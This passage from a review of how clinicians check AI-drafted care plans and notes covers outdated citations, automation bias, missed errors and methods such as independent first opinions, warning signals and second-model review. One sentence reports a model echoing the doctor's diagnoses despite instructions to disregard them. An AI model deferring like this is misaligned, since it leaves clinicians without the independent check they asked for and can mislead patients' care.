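That figure probably understates the problem in care plans, since the judge saw no patient record. The sentence "Adults with high blood pressure can start with an ACE inhibitor" may match its quotation exactly, and the fault appears only when someone applies it to the pregnant woman. The quoted sentence also may not name the exceptions. A guideline may put them in a separate chapter, and a trial report lists its exclusion criteria in the methods section.

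### Superseded and retracted sources

Two of Zhang and colleagues' guidelines show how an accurate quotation can be out of date. The 2019 American guideline on preventing heart disease recommends drugs for some people with a blood pressure of 130/80 or more if their ten-year risk of heart disease or stroke is at least 10%. The 2025 blood pressure guideline sets the risk threshold at 7.5% and uses a newer risk calculator. A draft could quote the 2019 sentence accurately, link to the right page and still apply a rule that the same organisations have replaced.

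Zhang and colleagues warn that cited sources may be outdated, but neither they nor Seo and colleagues counted how many were, so it is uncertain how common the problem is. An AI that retrieves its sources can still cite an old guideline, because the old version usually stays online and may match the query as well as its replacement does.

Retracted studies pose a similar risk. The journal normally marks its own copy as retracted, but a copy on another site, or a passage stored in a retrieval database before the retraction, may carry no warning. PubMed, the US government's index of medical papers, labels retracted articles, so checking there is safer than relying on the link in the draft.

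### Sound evidence in stronger words

The American heart guidelines use set phrases to show how strong their advice is. "Is recommended" is the strongest, "is reasonable" is weaker, and "may be reasonable" is the weakest recommendation in favour of doing something. A draft that changes "may be reasonable" to "should" presents an option as an obligation. In Zhang and colleagues' test, 4.2% of claims with a genuine quotation (293 of 7,049) overstated the quotation's strength in this way. The rate for Opus 5 was 6.2%.

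A draft can overstate a small study even when it quotes the numbers correctly. Suppose a trial gives a drug to 20 patients and a placebo to 20 others, and four relapse on the drug compared with eight on the placebo. "The drug halved relapses" accurately describes those 40 people. But the 95% confidence interval for the relative risk runs from about 0.18 to 1.40, so the result is compatible with both a large benefit and a 40% increase in relapses. A draft that cites the trial for "reduces relapses by 50%" leaves out this uncertainty.

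Seo and colleagues also rated 27.1% of citations as coming from an unsuitable type of source for the subject, such as a personal blog cited for a medical claim. GPT-5 often misreported its sources but chose unsuitable ones only 8.0% of the time, while the Claude Haiku model reported its sources more faithfully but chose unsuitable ones 30.1% of the time. A reviewer therefore can't assume that a draft reports a respectable source correctly.

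### Clinical tools against general models

A tool that searches only medical literature should at least avoid the blogs, but researchers disagree on whether its answers are better overall. In NOHARM, described earlier, clinical retrieval tools made fewer severe errors than general models. Eric Oermann and colleagues at NYU Langone reported the opposite in *Nature Medicine* in June 2026. Feng, Patel and colleagues then found in favour of OpenEvidence in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026).

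| Study | Questions | Graders | Clinical tools | Better rated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NOHARM | 100 written consultations with specialists, plus variants | software, using physicians' ratings of each action | OpenEvidence, Doximity, Amboss, Glass Health | clinical tools |
| Oermann and colleagues | 500 exam questions, 500 health conversations, 100 clinicians' queries to a general LLM | three LLMs for the benchmarks, 12 clinicians for the queries | OpenEvidence, UpToDate Expert AI | general models |
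| Feng and colleagues | 620 physicians' queries to OpenEvidence, plus 187 benchmark questions | 149 physicians, matched by specialty | OpenEvidence | OpenEvidence |

In Oermann and colleagues' study, the best general models outscored OpenEvidence by wide margins. EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* reports scores of 97.4% against 89.6% on the exam questions and 88.0% against 62.6% on the health conversations. CED Clinic's *General Purpose AI Models Beat Clinical AI Tools in Medical Study* reports that both clinical tools did about as well on the clinicians' queries as Google's AI Overview, the summary above ordinary search results.

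Where the questions came from may explain part of the conflict. General models won on questions that clinicians had asked a general model, while OpenEvidence won on questions that physicians had asked it. Feng and colleagues suggest that clinicians use the two for different purposes. Adam Rodman, a senior author of NOHARM, told Spichak that he looks up a drug dose in OpenEvidence but takes a tricky case to a general model. This difference in use can't be the whole explanation, because the clinical tools still won on NOHARM, which consists of puzzling cases.

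Graders also rewarded different things. NOHARM focuses on missing actions, which suits tools with standing instructions to be thorough. In Oermann and colleagues' study, clinicians scored each answer separately for correctness, clarity, completeness and safety. Marzyeh Ghassemi of MIT told Spichak that such holistic ratings favour the more fluent general models. But the physicians in Feng and colleagues' study also gave overall impressions, comparing two answers side by side, and they preferred OpenEvidence.

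The studies also used different model versions. Oermann and colleagues used GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, while Feng and colleagues used GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. OpenEvidence publishes no version number, so outsiders can't tell how much it changed between the studies. According to TechTarget, the company claims that a later model correctly answered all 660 questions on the same type of exam.

OpenEvidence has a stake in much of this evidence. It ran the survey for Feng and colleagues, emailing 12,000 physicians and paying those who took part, although the researchers were independent and specified the analysis in advance. Only 1.2% of the physicians completed the survey. The company also asked *Nature Medicine* to retract Oermann and colleagues' paper, alleging an undisclosed conflict of interest and complaining that general models had been trained on the benchmark answers. Oermann stands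 by the study and says the authors made the required disclosures. The complaint about training data is reasonable for the two public benchmarks, but it doesn't apply to the 100 clinicians' queries.

NOHARM seems the most useful of the three for judging a care plan because it scores the actions a patient would receive. Two of its senior authors report consulting for Google, which makes general models, so their financial ties don't obviously favour the clinical tools. Still, the conflict is a good reason not to choose a product based on one ranking.

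None of the three studies established whether the tools' citations support their advice. Wu and colleagues left citations out of NOHARM's scoring. The physicians in Feng and colleagues' study rated OpenEvidence highest for source quality, but in the main analysis they saw only the text of the answers, without the citations. The physicians agreed on which answer was easier to verify only slightly more than would be expected by chance.

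### How to check a citation

Primary care doctors interviewed for *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in Primary Care* said that checking an LLM's references reassured them. Findings by Chanda and colleagues partly justify this. They asked 46 dermatology physicians to judge whether CORA's citations supported its answers. CORA was right 92.9% of the time when most raters found at least one supportive citation, and 65.8% of the time otherwise.

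A wrong answer is more dangerous when its citation appears to support it. Physicians who had started with the right answer abandoned it in 15 of 23 such cases, compared with 2 of 25 when no citation seemed to support the wrong answer. The numbers are small, but these physicians had the sources in front of them and were asked to assess them. Finding a sentence in the source that agrees with the draft is therefore only part of the check.

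Suppose the plan for the pregnant woman reads "Start enalapril 5 mg daily to prevent a stroke" and cites a guideline. Enalapril is an ACE inhibitor. The reviewer opens the link and, if it fails, searches for the title. If that fails too, the reviewer treats the advice as uncited. Once the guideline is found, the reviewer searches it for the drug's name and reads the whole paragraph, looking for conditions and for words such as "may".

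The reviewer then compares the source's population, dose and outcome with the draft. The population should include this patient, since a guideline for adults in general doesn't establish what is safe in pregnancy. The dose should match in amount, unit and frequency. The outcome should be the one claimed in the draft, since a drug shown to lower blood pressure hasn't necessarily been shown to prevent strokes. Finally, the reviewer checks the source's date and searches for a newer edition or a retraction notice.

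Here the check fails because the cited source covers a different population, and guidance on pregnancy would recommend a different drug, such as labetalol. In other cases, the advice may still be correct even though the citation doesn't support it, so the reviewer has to look up the answer independently. A busy clinician can't do this for every reference and should start with the citations for actions that would do the most harm if they were wrong.

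## Why clinicians miss errors in AI drafts

All the checks described so far depend on a clinician reading the draft and noticing its errors. AHRQ, the US government agency for research on healthcare quality, warns that people do not always review AI output effectively or consistently.

*For the record*, a review of voice technology in dentistry and wider healthcare, reports that human checking reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. But speech-recognition errors are often easy to notice because a misheard word tends to make its sentence nonsensical, whereas an LLM's errors seldom stand out in this way.

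Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite other evidence that should have led one to reject it. Clinicians also make the opposite mistake and reject output they should have used. *Trusted but Not Fully Verified* (Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard terms "misuse" for relying on automation too much and "disuse" for rejecting it without good reason.

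### Attention falls when most drafts are right

Suppose one draft in 20 contains an important error. A clinician who checks every line will find nothing important in the other 19, and the time spent on them will seem wasted. The chance that 20 drafts in a row contain no important error is 36% (0.95^20), so a clinician can easily go a whole day without seeing why checking matters.

A clinician's own experience also makes the tool look better than it is, because clinicians don't know about the errors they miss. If one draft in 20 contains an error and the clinician catches only half of the errors, they see an error in about one draft in 40. The chance of seeing none in 20 drafts rises from 36% to 60%. They may then trust the drafts more, check them less and catch even fewer errors.

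The survey by Stoiacovici and colleagues is consistent with this. Between January and March 2026, 126 physicians, nurses and public health specialists at a hospital in Timișoara, Romania, answered questions about their use of AI. Of these, 56 used AI, mostly ChatGPT, for documentation at least weekly. They said they checked an average of 70% of its output line by line. Among these 56, 73% worried about factual errors, and 64% had come across an error that could have affected a patient.

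Users who trusted the output more tended to check less of it (a correlation of −0.31). Trust may make people check less, or people who check less may see fewer errors and so trust the output more. Both may be true, and a single survey can't tell them apart. The figures are self-reported, and people may overstate how carefully they check.

A more accurate model may leave patients no safer if clinicians check its drafts less carefully. In a hypothetical example, 20% of drafts contain an error and clinicians miss 30% of those errors, so 6% of signed documents are wrong. If a better model halves the error rate to 10% but clinicians now miss 60% of the errors, the result is still 6%. Wu and colleagues have the same worry, that harmful errors become harder to detect as systems become more capable.

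Relying on AI may weaken clinicians' skills as well as their attention. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects physicians' reasoning, describes doctors who had routinely used AI to find polyps during colonoscopy. Their detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% before the period of routine use to 22.4% after it. A before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes, and finding polyps is a different task from checking text. But a clinician who seldom writes a plan from scratch could plausibly become worse at noticing what is missing from a draft.

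### Four flawed messages among 18

Researchers from MedStar Health, Georgetown University and the Naval Research Laboratory tested whether doctors catch errors in AI-drafted replies to patients' online messages. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* reports that 20 primary care doctors from the Baltimore–Washington area reviewed and edited 18 drafts in a simulation. Four of the drafts each contained a significant error: a misspelled drug name, outdated advice about COVID-19 vaccination, a failure to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot, and a child's diabetic ketoacidosis (a life-threatening build-up of acid in the blood) treated as a stomach bug.

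At least 13 of the 20 doctors missed each error, and between seven and nine sent each flawed message unedited. Only one doctor corrected all four errors. Five noticed the ketoacidosis, although the child had textbook signs of it. Afterwards, 90% of the doctors said they trusted the AI's performance, and 75% thought the drafts were safe to use.

The researchers suggest that the doctors became less vigilant because most of the drafts were fine. If so, vigilance may fall further in a clinic where fewer than four drafts in 18 contain a serious error. However, the experiment didn't test this explanation, and inattention explains some of the four errors better than others. A doctor can easily read past a misspelled drug name, but even a careful reader will accept outdated vaccination advice if they don't know it has changed. Sánchez cites research in which gaps in knowledge contributed to diagnostic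 failure about as much as cognitive biases did.

All 20 doctors worked from drafts, so the experiment doesn't show how many would have missed the ketoacidosis if they had written the reply themselves, though some probably would have. Still, the miss rates are high enough that a doctor's approval is weak evidence that a message is safe.

### The draft changes what the reader looks for

A doctor who reads a parent's message about a vomiting child asks what is wrong with the child. If an AI-drafted reply about a stomach virus is already on the screen, the doctor is more likely to ask whether the reply is acceptable. Advice about rest and fluids is acceptable for a stomach virus, so the doctor may approve it even if the child has ketoacidosis. To discover the ketoacidosis, the doctor has to set the reply aside and go back to the parent's message.

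Checking a plan against a long chart is harder still. Sánchez notes that working memory holds about four items, so a reader can't keep all of a patient's diagnoses, drugs and test results in mind while reading the plan. They have to keep returning to the chart, and they have little reason to do so when the plan reads well.

*Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2025) measured how closely clinicians keep to a draft. Six emergency physicians in Seoul wrote discharge notes for 50 cases, and an hour later they edited a small LLM's drafts for the same cases. On a scale where 1 means complete overlap in wording, the edited notes scored an average of 0.83 against the AI draft and 0.69 against the note that the same physician had written an hour earlier.

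Some of this overlap is unavoidable because editing is quicker than rewriting. It did no obvious damage here, since independent raters preferred the edited notes to the ones the physicians had written alone. But the experiment shows that clinicians who are given a draft can leave out much of what they would have written themselves, including facts that only they would have thought to mention.

The physicians also spent less time on each note, with the median falling from 69.5 seconds to 32. That is long enough to read a short note but not to compare it carefully with a chart.

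### Errors that look right

Reviewers are better at removing things that never happened. One of the Seoul drafts recorded a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians deleted them, and the one who didn't was the least experienced.

A trial in a paediatric emergency department suggests that wrong versions of true information are much harder to catch. *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) describes the trial's preprint, published in October 2026. Researchers randomly assigned 153 children's discharge documents either to the usual template or to drafting by an open-weight model on the hospital's own computers. In 58 of the 117 cases analysed, clinicians reviewed an AI draft before signing.

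| Error in the AI drafts | Number | Corrected | Left in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported addition | 22 | 18 | 4 |
| Abbreviation expanded wrongly | 22 | 6 | 16 |

A wrongly expanded abbreviation is harder to notice than an unsupported addition, such as an X-ray that was never ordered, because the addition conflicts with what a clinician who has just treated the child remembers. The wrong expansion uses real medical words and usually appears where the reader expects to find something. For example, if the chart reads "abdomen NAD", meaning "nothing abnormal detected", the draft may expand it to "no acute distress", another meaning of NAD. Both phrases are reassuring, so the sentence still fits a child who is well enough to go home. But the draft now describes only how the child looked and no longer records that the abdominal examination was normal.

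The percentages are uncertain because there were only 22 errors of each kind. The 95% confidence intervals are about 61% to 93% for additions and 13% to 48% for abbreviations. These intervals don't overlap, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The evidence would be weaker if a few recurring abbreviations or a few reviewers accounted for most of the 22 abbreviation errors. Some clinicians may also have noticed a wrong expansion and left it because it seemed harmless.

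The assessors rated no discrepancy in the 117 final records as seriously consequential, and families understood the two kinds of document equally well. The trial is therefore better evidence about which errors pass review than about harm to patients. A similar mistake could matter more in an adult with many diseases and drugs, whose chart contains many more abbreviations.

### Wrong suggestions and trained physicians

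In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues measured how much wrong LLM suggestions affect physicians' diagnoses. Between June and August 2025, they gave 44 physicians in Pakistan 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed 20 hours of training on LLMs, including how to evaluate the output critically.

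Half of the physicians could consult ChatGPT-4o's original suggestions, and the other half could consult versions in which the researchers had planted errors in three of the six cases. Both groups were free to ignore the suggestions and could also use conventional sources. Three physicians who didn't know the group assignments scored the differentials, the evidence given for and against each diagnosis, and the proposed next steps.

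Physicians given sound suggestions scored 84.9% on average, and those given flawed ones scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval in the preprint, 8.3 to 19.7). The leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with sound suggestions and 76.1% of cases with flawed ones.

These averages understate the effect of a wrong suggestion, because half of the suggestions in the second group were sound. If the planted errors didn't affect scores in the three cases with sound suggestions, the whole 11.6-point difference came from the three flawed cases, where it would average about 23 points. For the leading diagnosis, the same calculation gives about 29 points.

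By the same arithmetic, if all six cases were equally difficult, the physicians still named the right leading diagnosis in about 62% of the cases where the model's suggestion contained planted errors. Some must have disagreed with the model, and others may never have consulted it.

The physicians were still susceptible to wrong suggestions after the 20 hours of training, but the trial had no untrained group, so it doesn't show whether the training helped.

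### Is the effect specific to machines?

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu replied that the result shows the ordinary effect of wrong information, not a bias specific to machines. Their objection is reasonable, because a physician given another patient's blood results will also do worse than one given the right results, and that wouldn't show a bias towards laboratories.

Settling the question would take a control group that received the same wrong suggestions, word for word, from a person such as a senior colleague. Another group would need to receive the sound suggestions from the same person. The effect specific to machines is then the drop in score caused by a machine's errors minus the drop caused by a person's:

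$$\text{machine-specific effect} = (S_{\text{AI, right}} - S_{\text{AI, wrong}}) - (S_{\text{person, right}} - S_{\text{person, wrong}})$$

Here *S* is the average score of each group. If wrong suggestions lowered scores by 23 points whether they came from an AI or a colleague, the effect specific to machines would be zero. If the colleague's wrong suggestions lowered scores by only 13 points, the effect would be 10 points. It could also be negative, since physicians may defer more to a senior colleague than to software. *ROUNDS*, described earlier, used a similar design to test LLMs, attributing the same wrong diagnosis to clinicians or to neighbours.

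The trial also had no group without suggestions, so it can't show how much of the difference in scores came from wrong suggestions doing harm and how much from the absence of sound ones. Its figures imply that physicians scored about 85% on the flawed cases with sound suggestions and 62% with wrong ones. If unaided physicians would have scored 75%, about 10 of the 23 points would reflect the missing help, and only 13 would reflect harm from the wrong suggestions. *Human AI dyads need new evaluation models* summarises a 2026 editorial in which Rodman and Zwaan call for studies of whether clinicians working with AI do better than clinicians reasoning without it.

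Sánchez treats findings from trials that lack a necessary comparison group as signals to investigate further. The claim that physicians defer to machines in particular seems to belong in that category. The narrower finding, that wrong suggestions from an LLM made trained physicians less accurate than sound ones did, comes from a randomised comparison and doesn't depend on the missing groups. It matters for patients even if a colleague's mistakes would mislead physicians just as much.

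### Sound suggestions that physicians left out

Physicians also fail to use good advice. In April 2026, Wu and colleagues ran a randomised study in which 101 US physicians, mostly in internal, family and emergency medicine, wrote management plans for cases from the NOHARM benchmark. Each physician wrote two plans with access to web searches and reference works but no AI, two with access to a chat window connected to GPT-5.4, and two with access to anything they liked. The order varied between physicians, and NOHARM's software graders scored all 606 plans.

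Physicians scored higher when they could use AI, but Wu and colleagues describe the gains as modest. One reason is that only 72 of the 101 physicians sent the assistant any messages. The gap between plans written with AI and plans written without it was wider than the gap between the assigned groups. Comparing plans by actual AI use is less reliable, though, because physicians who chose to use AI may have differed in skill or used it for different kinds of cases.

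In 222 conversations, physicians who did use the assistant, GPT-5.4, left many of its appropriate suggestions out of their plans. They also thought of appropriate actions that it had missed. Wu and colleagues calculated that adding all of the assistant's recommendations to the physicians' plans would have produced higher scores than either the physicians' actual plans or the assistant's answers. In practice, physicians with AI scored lower than leading LLMs working alone.

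Sánchez describes a similar gap in an earlier randomised trial of diagnostic reasoning. Physicians scored 76% with access to GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

Some missing suggestions were not mistakes. Wu and colleagues suspect that generalists may not see advice and follow-up as part of a consultation answer, even though the instructions called for them. Because NOHARM does not account for cost, physicians could also lose points for leaving out a marginally useful test. Physicians sent an average of 1.8 messages per case, and those who sent more did not write better plans.

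How a product presents its advice may explain why inattention leads to opposite errors in different studies. The doctors reviewing patient messages started with a finished reply, so anything they overlooked remained in the message. Physicians in the NOHARM study had to write their own plans, which left out any suggestion they overlooked. The same hurried physician could therefore accept too much from a tool that fills in the record, but miss useful advice from one that answers in a separate window. No study here has compared the two arrangements directly.

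### How one reviewer can accept too much and too little

Chanda and colleagues measured both failures in the same people. The 46 physicians who judged citations from CORA, the dermatology system, first answered each question alone and could then change their answer after seeing CORA's. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, and only one physician did worse with CORA.

In 171 instances, the physician was wrong at first and CORA was right. The physician switched to the right answer in 110 of them (64.3%) and failed to do so in 61. In another 48 instances, the physician was right at first and CORA was wrong. The physician kept the right answer in 31 of these (64.6%) and gave it up in 17. Both failure rates were about 35%. There were more failures to take correct advice only because CORA was usually right when the two disagreed.

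Reviewers can't see directly whether a suggestion is right, so they have to judge how plausible it seems. They may reject a correct suggestion because they have never encountered the disease, or accept a wrong one because it matches what they already suspect.

A simple model shows why greater caution alone doesn't solve the problem. Suppose each suggestion causes the reviewer some doubt, and the amount is normally distributed for both correct and wrong suggestions. Wrong suggestions cause one standard deviation more doubt on average, but the two distributions overlap. The reviewer rejects any suggestion that causes more than a certain amount of doubt.

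| Reviewer | Wrong suggestions accepted | Right suggestions rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptical | 16% | 50% |
| Moderate | 31% | 31% |
| Trusting | 50% | 16% |

Warning trusting reviewers that LLMs make mistakes may make them sceptical, so that they catch more errors but also reject more good advice. To reduce both missed errors and rejected good advice, reviewers need better evidence about which suggestions are wrong, such as a fact in the chart that contradicts one.

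*Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) reports that physicians trusted 67 incorrect outputs from a reasoning model and distrusted 37 correct ones. With an agentic system, which can carry out several steps before it answers, they trusted 49 incorrect outputs and distrusted five correct ones. Most of the improvement came from physicians distrusting fewer correct outputs, and they still trusted many incorrect ones.

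The physicians seem to have judged answers partly by the reasoning that came with them. In 50 cases, they rejected the agentic system's reasoning as circular or invented, and in 49 of those they also did not rank its final answer first. Judging answers this way is sensible, but it does not protect against a wrong answer whose reasoning looks sound.

### Why counting edits measures neither failure

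Record systems can easily log how much clinicians change in a draft. But a manager can't conclude from a low count that the drafts are good, or from a high count that clinicians review them carefully.

The number of edits a clinician makes to a draft doesn't show whether they corrected its errors. Suppose a draft contains 20 statements, two of them wrong. One clinician corrects both errors, while another rewords two correct statements and leaves the errors in. Both have made two edits, but only the first has made the draft safe. A third clinician who turns ten of the statements into a bullet list makes the most edits without correcting either error.

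Real edits also mix corrections with changes in presentation. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* found that clinicians corrected names, doses and test details, but also turned paragraphs into lists, moved facts to other sections and cut repetition. In the paediatric trial, clinicians edited 48 of the 58 AI drafts (83%), yet 20 of the 44 errors listed above remained. In the patient-message experiment, at least 13 doctors missed each error but at most nine sent the draft unchanged, so at least four doctors per flawed message must have edited the text without correcting the error.

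Editing can also make a draft slightly less complete and less correct. In Song and colleagues' study, raters gave the unedited drafts 4.34 for completeness and 4.45 for correctness on a scale from 1 to 5. After physicians edited them, the scores fell to 4.23 and 4.38. Conciseness rose from 3.98 to 4.23, so the physicians probably removed some useful content along with the padding. The losses are small, and the raters agreed only moderately about completeness and less about correctness. In an analysis of only the first rating of each case, conciseness was the only clear difference.

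A low count of changes is just as ambiguous. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, a study in African primary care, clinicians made no changes in response to the LLM's advice in 62% of visits. Their original plans may have needed no change, the advice may have been poor, or the clinicians may have ignored good advice.

Measuring the two failures requires comparing both the original draft and the signed version with the source record, then counting the errors the clinician corrected, the errors that remain, and the correct statements the clinician removed or spoiled. Even this comparison misses advice given outside the draft. In the NOHARM study, the sound suggestions that physicians ignored appeared only in the chat transcripts, so a log of edits to the plans would not show them.

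## Methods that help a reviewer find errors

A reviewer needs information beyond the draft's wording to catch more errors without rejecting more good advice. This could be a plan they sketched before reading the draft, a second model's answer, or the chart entry a sentence is based on. Researchers have tested several ways of supplying this information, but seldom on complete care plans.

### Forming a view before reading the draft

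Writing a short note before reading the draft can help reviewers avoid looking only for what the draft covers. A clinician who has written "vomiting, very thirsty, breathing fast: check blood sugar today" will notice that a draft reply about a stomach virus doesn't mention a blood test. The note can be that short, but it should cover the most likely diagnosis, the most dangerous one and whatever has to happen today.

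Everett and colleagues tested whether it matters if doctors consult the AI before or after giving their own answers. All 70 doctors used the same customised GPT-4. The 27 doctors in the first-opinion group pasted each case into the system and read its differential diagnosis and proposed next steps before answering. The 43 in the second-opinion group answered first, using conventional resources, then pasted in the case with their answers and could revise them. Both groups could see a table showing where the doctor's and the model's answers agreed and disagreed.

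The first-opinion group averaged 85% and the second-opinion group 82%. The 95% confidence interval for the difference was about −2 to 8 points, so the trial could easily have missed a modest advantage for seeing the AI first. On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, the first-opinion group scored 8.9 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16).

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) seems to support the opposite conclusion. In the study, 153 primary care physicians diagnosed skin diseases from photographs with help from an image-recognition model that was right about 79% of the time. Some physicians also saw an explanation written by an LLM. One group made each diagnosis alone before seeing the AI's answer, while the other saw the answer from the start and then reconsidered with it hidden.

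Whether the AI came first made no difference to the physicians' final accuracy. But more physicians were "deferential" when it did, meaning they were right only on photographs where the AI was right. Among those who saw LLM explanations, the deferential share was 19 percentage points higher. The study appeared in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026. In Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, lead author Orson Xu calls the effect a form of automation bias.

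The "deferential" label is crude because it can include physicians who ignored the AI. Each physician saw only two or three photographs that the AI got wrong, and unaided physicians gave the right disease as their first diagnosis only 11.5% of the time. If the photographs the AI got wrong were no harder than the others, a physician who ignored the AI would still have about a 74% chance of getting all of them wrong and being labeled deferential. This inflates the deferential share in both groups, but it doesn't explain why the share was higher when the AI came first.

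The two studies conflict less than they appear to, because doctors' average accuracy can stay the same even when they defer to the AI more. Suppose an AI is right in 90 of 100 cases. Doctors who answer before seeing the AI's answer are right in 80 of those 90 cases and in 6 of the 10 where the AI is wrong. Doctors who see the AI's answer first are right in 84 of the 90 and 2 of the 10. Both groups get 86 cases right, but the doctors who answer first catch three times as many of the AI's errors and reject more of its correct advice.

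The second-opinion doctors in Everett and colleagues' trial also got a less independent opinion from the model. In a sample of 58 cases, the model's list included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 48% of the time in the second-opinion group, compared with 3% in the first-opinion group. The model sometimes followed the doctor's answer despite instructions to disregard it, so the second-opinion group may have missed some useful suggestions.

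Doctors can avoid this by writing down their own view and then giving the model the case without it. *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* suggests recording the clinician's and the model's judgements independently before sharing either, but only as a hypothesis. This seems a sensible default, since it keeps each opinion from influencing the other and takes little extra time. The second-opinion doctors took about a minute longer per case than the others (688 seconds against 631), but they were writing full answers, and the difference could be due to chance.

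The method can't supply knowledge that the reviewer lacks, and a reviewer can still abandon a sound first view because of a bad suggestion. After seeing the AI's opinion, the second-opinion doctors improved their final diagnosis or next steps in 52 cases but made them worse in 12. Before dropping an action from their own list, a reviewer should therefore be able to name the fact that makes it unnecessary. Feeling more confident is not a good enough reason to drop it. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* describes an experiment on difficult eye cases in which clinicians' confidence rose after they used a chatbot, even when they had changed a right answer to a wrong one.

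For a visit note, the clinician can likewise recall the consultation before opening the draft. They might list any drug changes, the important negative findings and the patient's main worry, since AI scribes often get these wrong or leave them out.

### Colour-coded confidence signals

In a randomised trial posted in June 2026, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues tested whether a colour-coded warning helps physicians notice errors in AI recommendations. Seventy-two physicians with training in AI diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations. As in their earlier trial, the researchers had planted serious errors in the recommendations for three cases. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, plus a percentage rating and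 a traffic-light colour for each case.

According to the trial's registration by Lahore University of Management Sciences, the colour depended on the average of three confidence ratings for the recommendation, one each from Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1. The light was red if the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was higher but below 100%, and green only if all three ratings were 100%. If the usual accuracy were 80%, for example, ratings of 90%, 85% and 50% would produce a red light because their average is 75%, even though two of them are above 80%.

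Physicians who saw the signals scored an average of 7.6 percentage points higher across all six cases (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). If the signals made no difference where the recommendation was sound, the gain on the three flawed cases was about 15 points. By the same kind of estimate, planted errors in the team's earlier trial lowered scores by about 23 points, so the signals may have prevented much of the damage but probably not all of it.

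The light probably had more effect than the accuracy figure, but the trial tested them together, so it can't confirm this. An accuracy figure that is the same for every case can make a reader more cautious in general, but it can't show which recommendation to doubt.

The benefit may be smaller in a clinic, where the errors would come from the model that wrote the draft. The researchers inserted the errors themselves, so the rating models were not especially likely to make the same ones. If GPT-5.1 gives a wrong dose because of something false it learned in training, it may well rate that dose highly, and models from other companies may have learned the same thing.

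Even a good warning signal can miss errors. Suppose 10 of 100 recommendations are wrong, and the signal flags 7 of those 10 and 18 of the 90 correct ones. A reviewer who checks the 25 flagged recommendations will find an error in about one in four, compared with one in ten overall. But the other 75 still contain three errors, which the reviewer will miss if they assume that unflagged recommendations are correct.

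### Asking again, or asking another model

Developers can use more structured methods than regenerating a draft or asking "Are you sure?", which are both unreliable tests. In self-review, a model revises its own answer. In a chain, a second model revises the first model's answer. In an ensemble, several models answer independently and another model combines their answers.

Wu and colleagues tried all three on the NOHARM cases with leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Answers scored 2.6 percentage points higher when a different model reviewed them than when the same model did. The choice of final reviewer made a bigger difference, and some teams did worse than a good model working alone. This may be because the last model decides what stays in the plan, so a weak one can delete good advice from a stronger one.

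Models from different companies help to the extent that they make different mistakes. If two models each miss a needed action with probability *p*, and their misses have correlation *ρ*, the chance that both miss it is

$$P(\text{both miss}) = p^2 + \rho\,p(1-p)$$

When each model misses the action 20% of the time, both miss it 4% of the time if their errors are independent (*ρ* = 0), 12% if *ρ* is 0.5, and 20% if they always miss it together. Wu and colleagues think their results reflect errors that are partly uncorrelated. Models from different companies do share some mistakes, as shown by the safety questions that both Claude and GPT models got wrong, so the benefit of using two models lies between these extremes.

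A clinician with access to two approved tools can apply the same idea by hand. They give both tools the same source record, keep the first draft out of the second prompt, and compare the plans. If one plan stops the patient's ibuprofen and the other doesn't mention it, the clinician knows to check the ibuprofen. Pasting in the first draft and asking for criticism is quicker, but the second model may simply agree with the draft.

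Agreement between the two plans is weaker evidence than it looks, partly because both models use the same input and can't account for a fact missing from it. Comparing two long plans also takes time. Wu and colleagues scored the models' combined answers, so their result doesn't show that clinicians make better decisions with two drafts than with one.

### Links to the record and automated fact-checking

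Some products link each sentence of a draft to a source passage. Clicking "No known drug allergies" might show the moment in the transcript when the clinician asked about allergies. The software can create the link while it writes, by recording which passage it is using, or afterwards, by searching the record for the passage closest in meaning to the sentence. A link made afterwards may lead to a passage on the same subject that says something different.

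Links should help most with fabrications and reversed negatives. A scribe that writes "no masses found" about an examination that never took place will have nothing relevant to link to. A reviewer who opens the link for a "positive" eye-movement test will see that the doctor recorded a negative result. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that people defer to software more when its output is harder to check. This indirectly supports using links, since they make checking easier.

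Links to sources stop helping if the reader treats the presence of a link as proof, and citations carry the same risk. A link may lead to a real but outdated entry, such as an old scan that graded a heart valve's narrowing as moderate. If the transcript contains a misheard drug name, the sentence will match its source, and only the audio could reveal the mistake.

Links also can't reveal an omission, since a missing sentence has no link to open. Software could instead list everything in the consultation that the note leaves out, but the list would be long. In Asgari and colleagues' consultations, transcripts averaged about 110 sentences, about four of which contained relevant facts missing from the note. Most of the other omitted sentences were greetings, repetition and small talk. The software would have to filter the list for relevance, which is the step where the scribe failed.

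Automated fact-checking saves the reviewer from opening every link. The software splits the draft into single facts, retrieves the chart passages relevant to each one, and uses an LLM to judge whether the passages support it. In the preprint on Epic's hospital summaries, the average summary contained about 60 facts, and the software flagged about seven. At 15 seconds per fact, checking only the flagged facts would take less than two minutes instead of 15.

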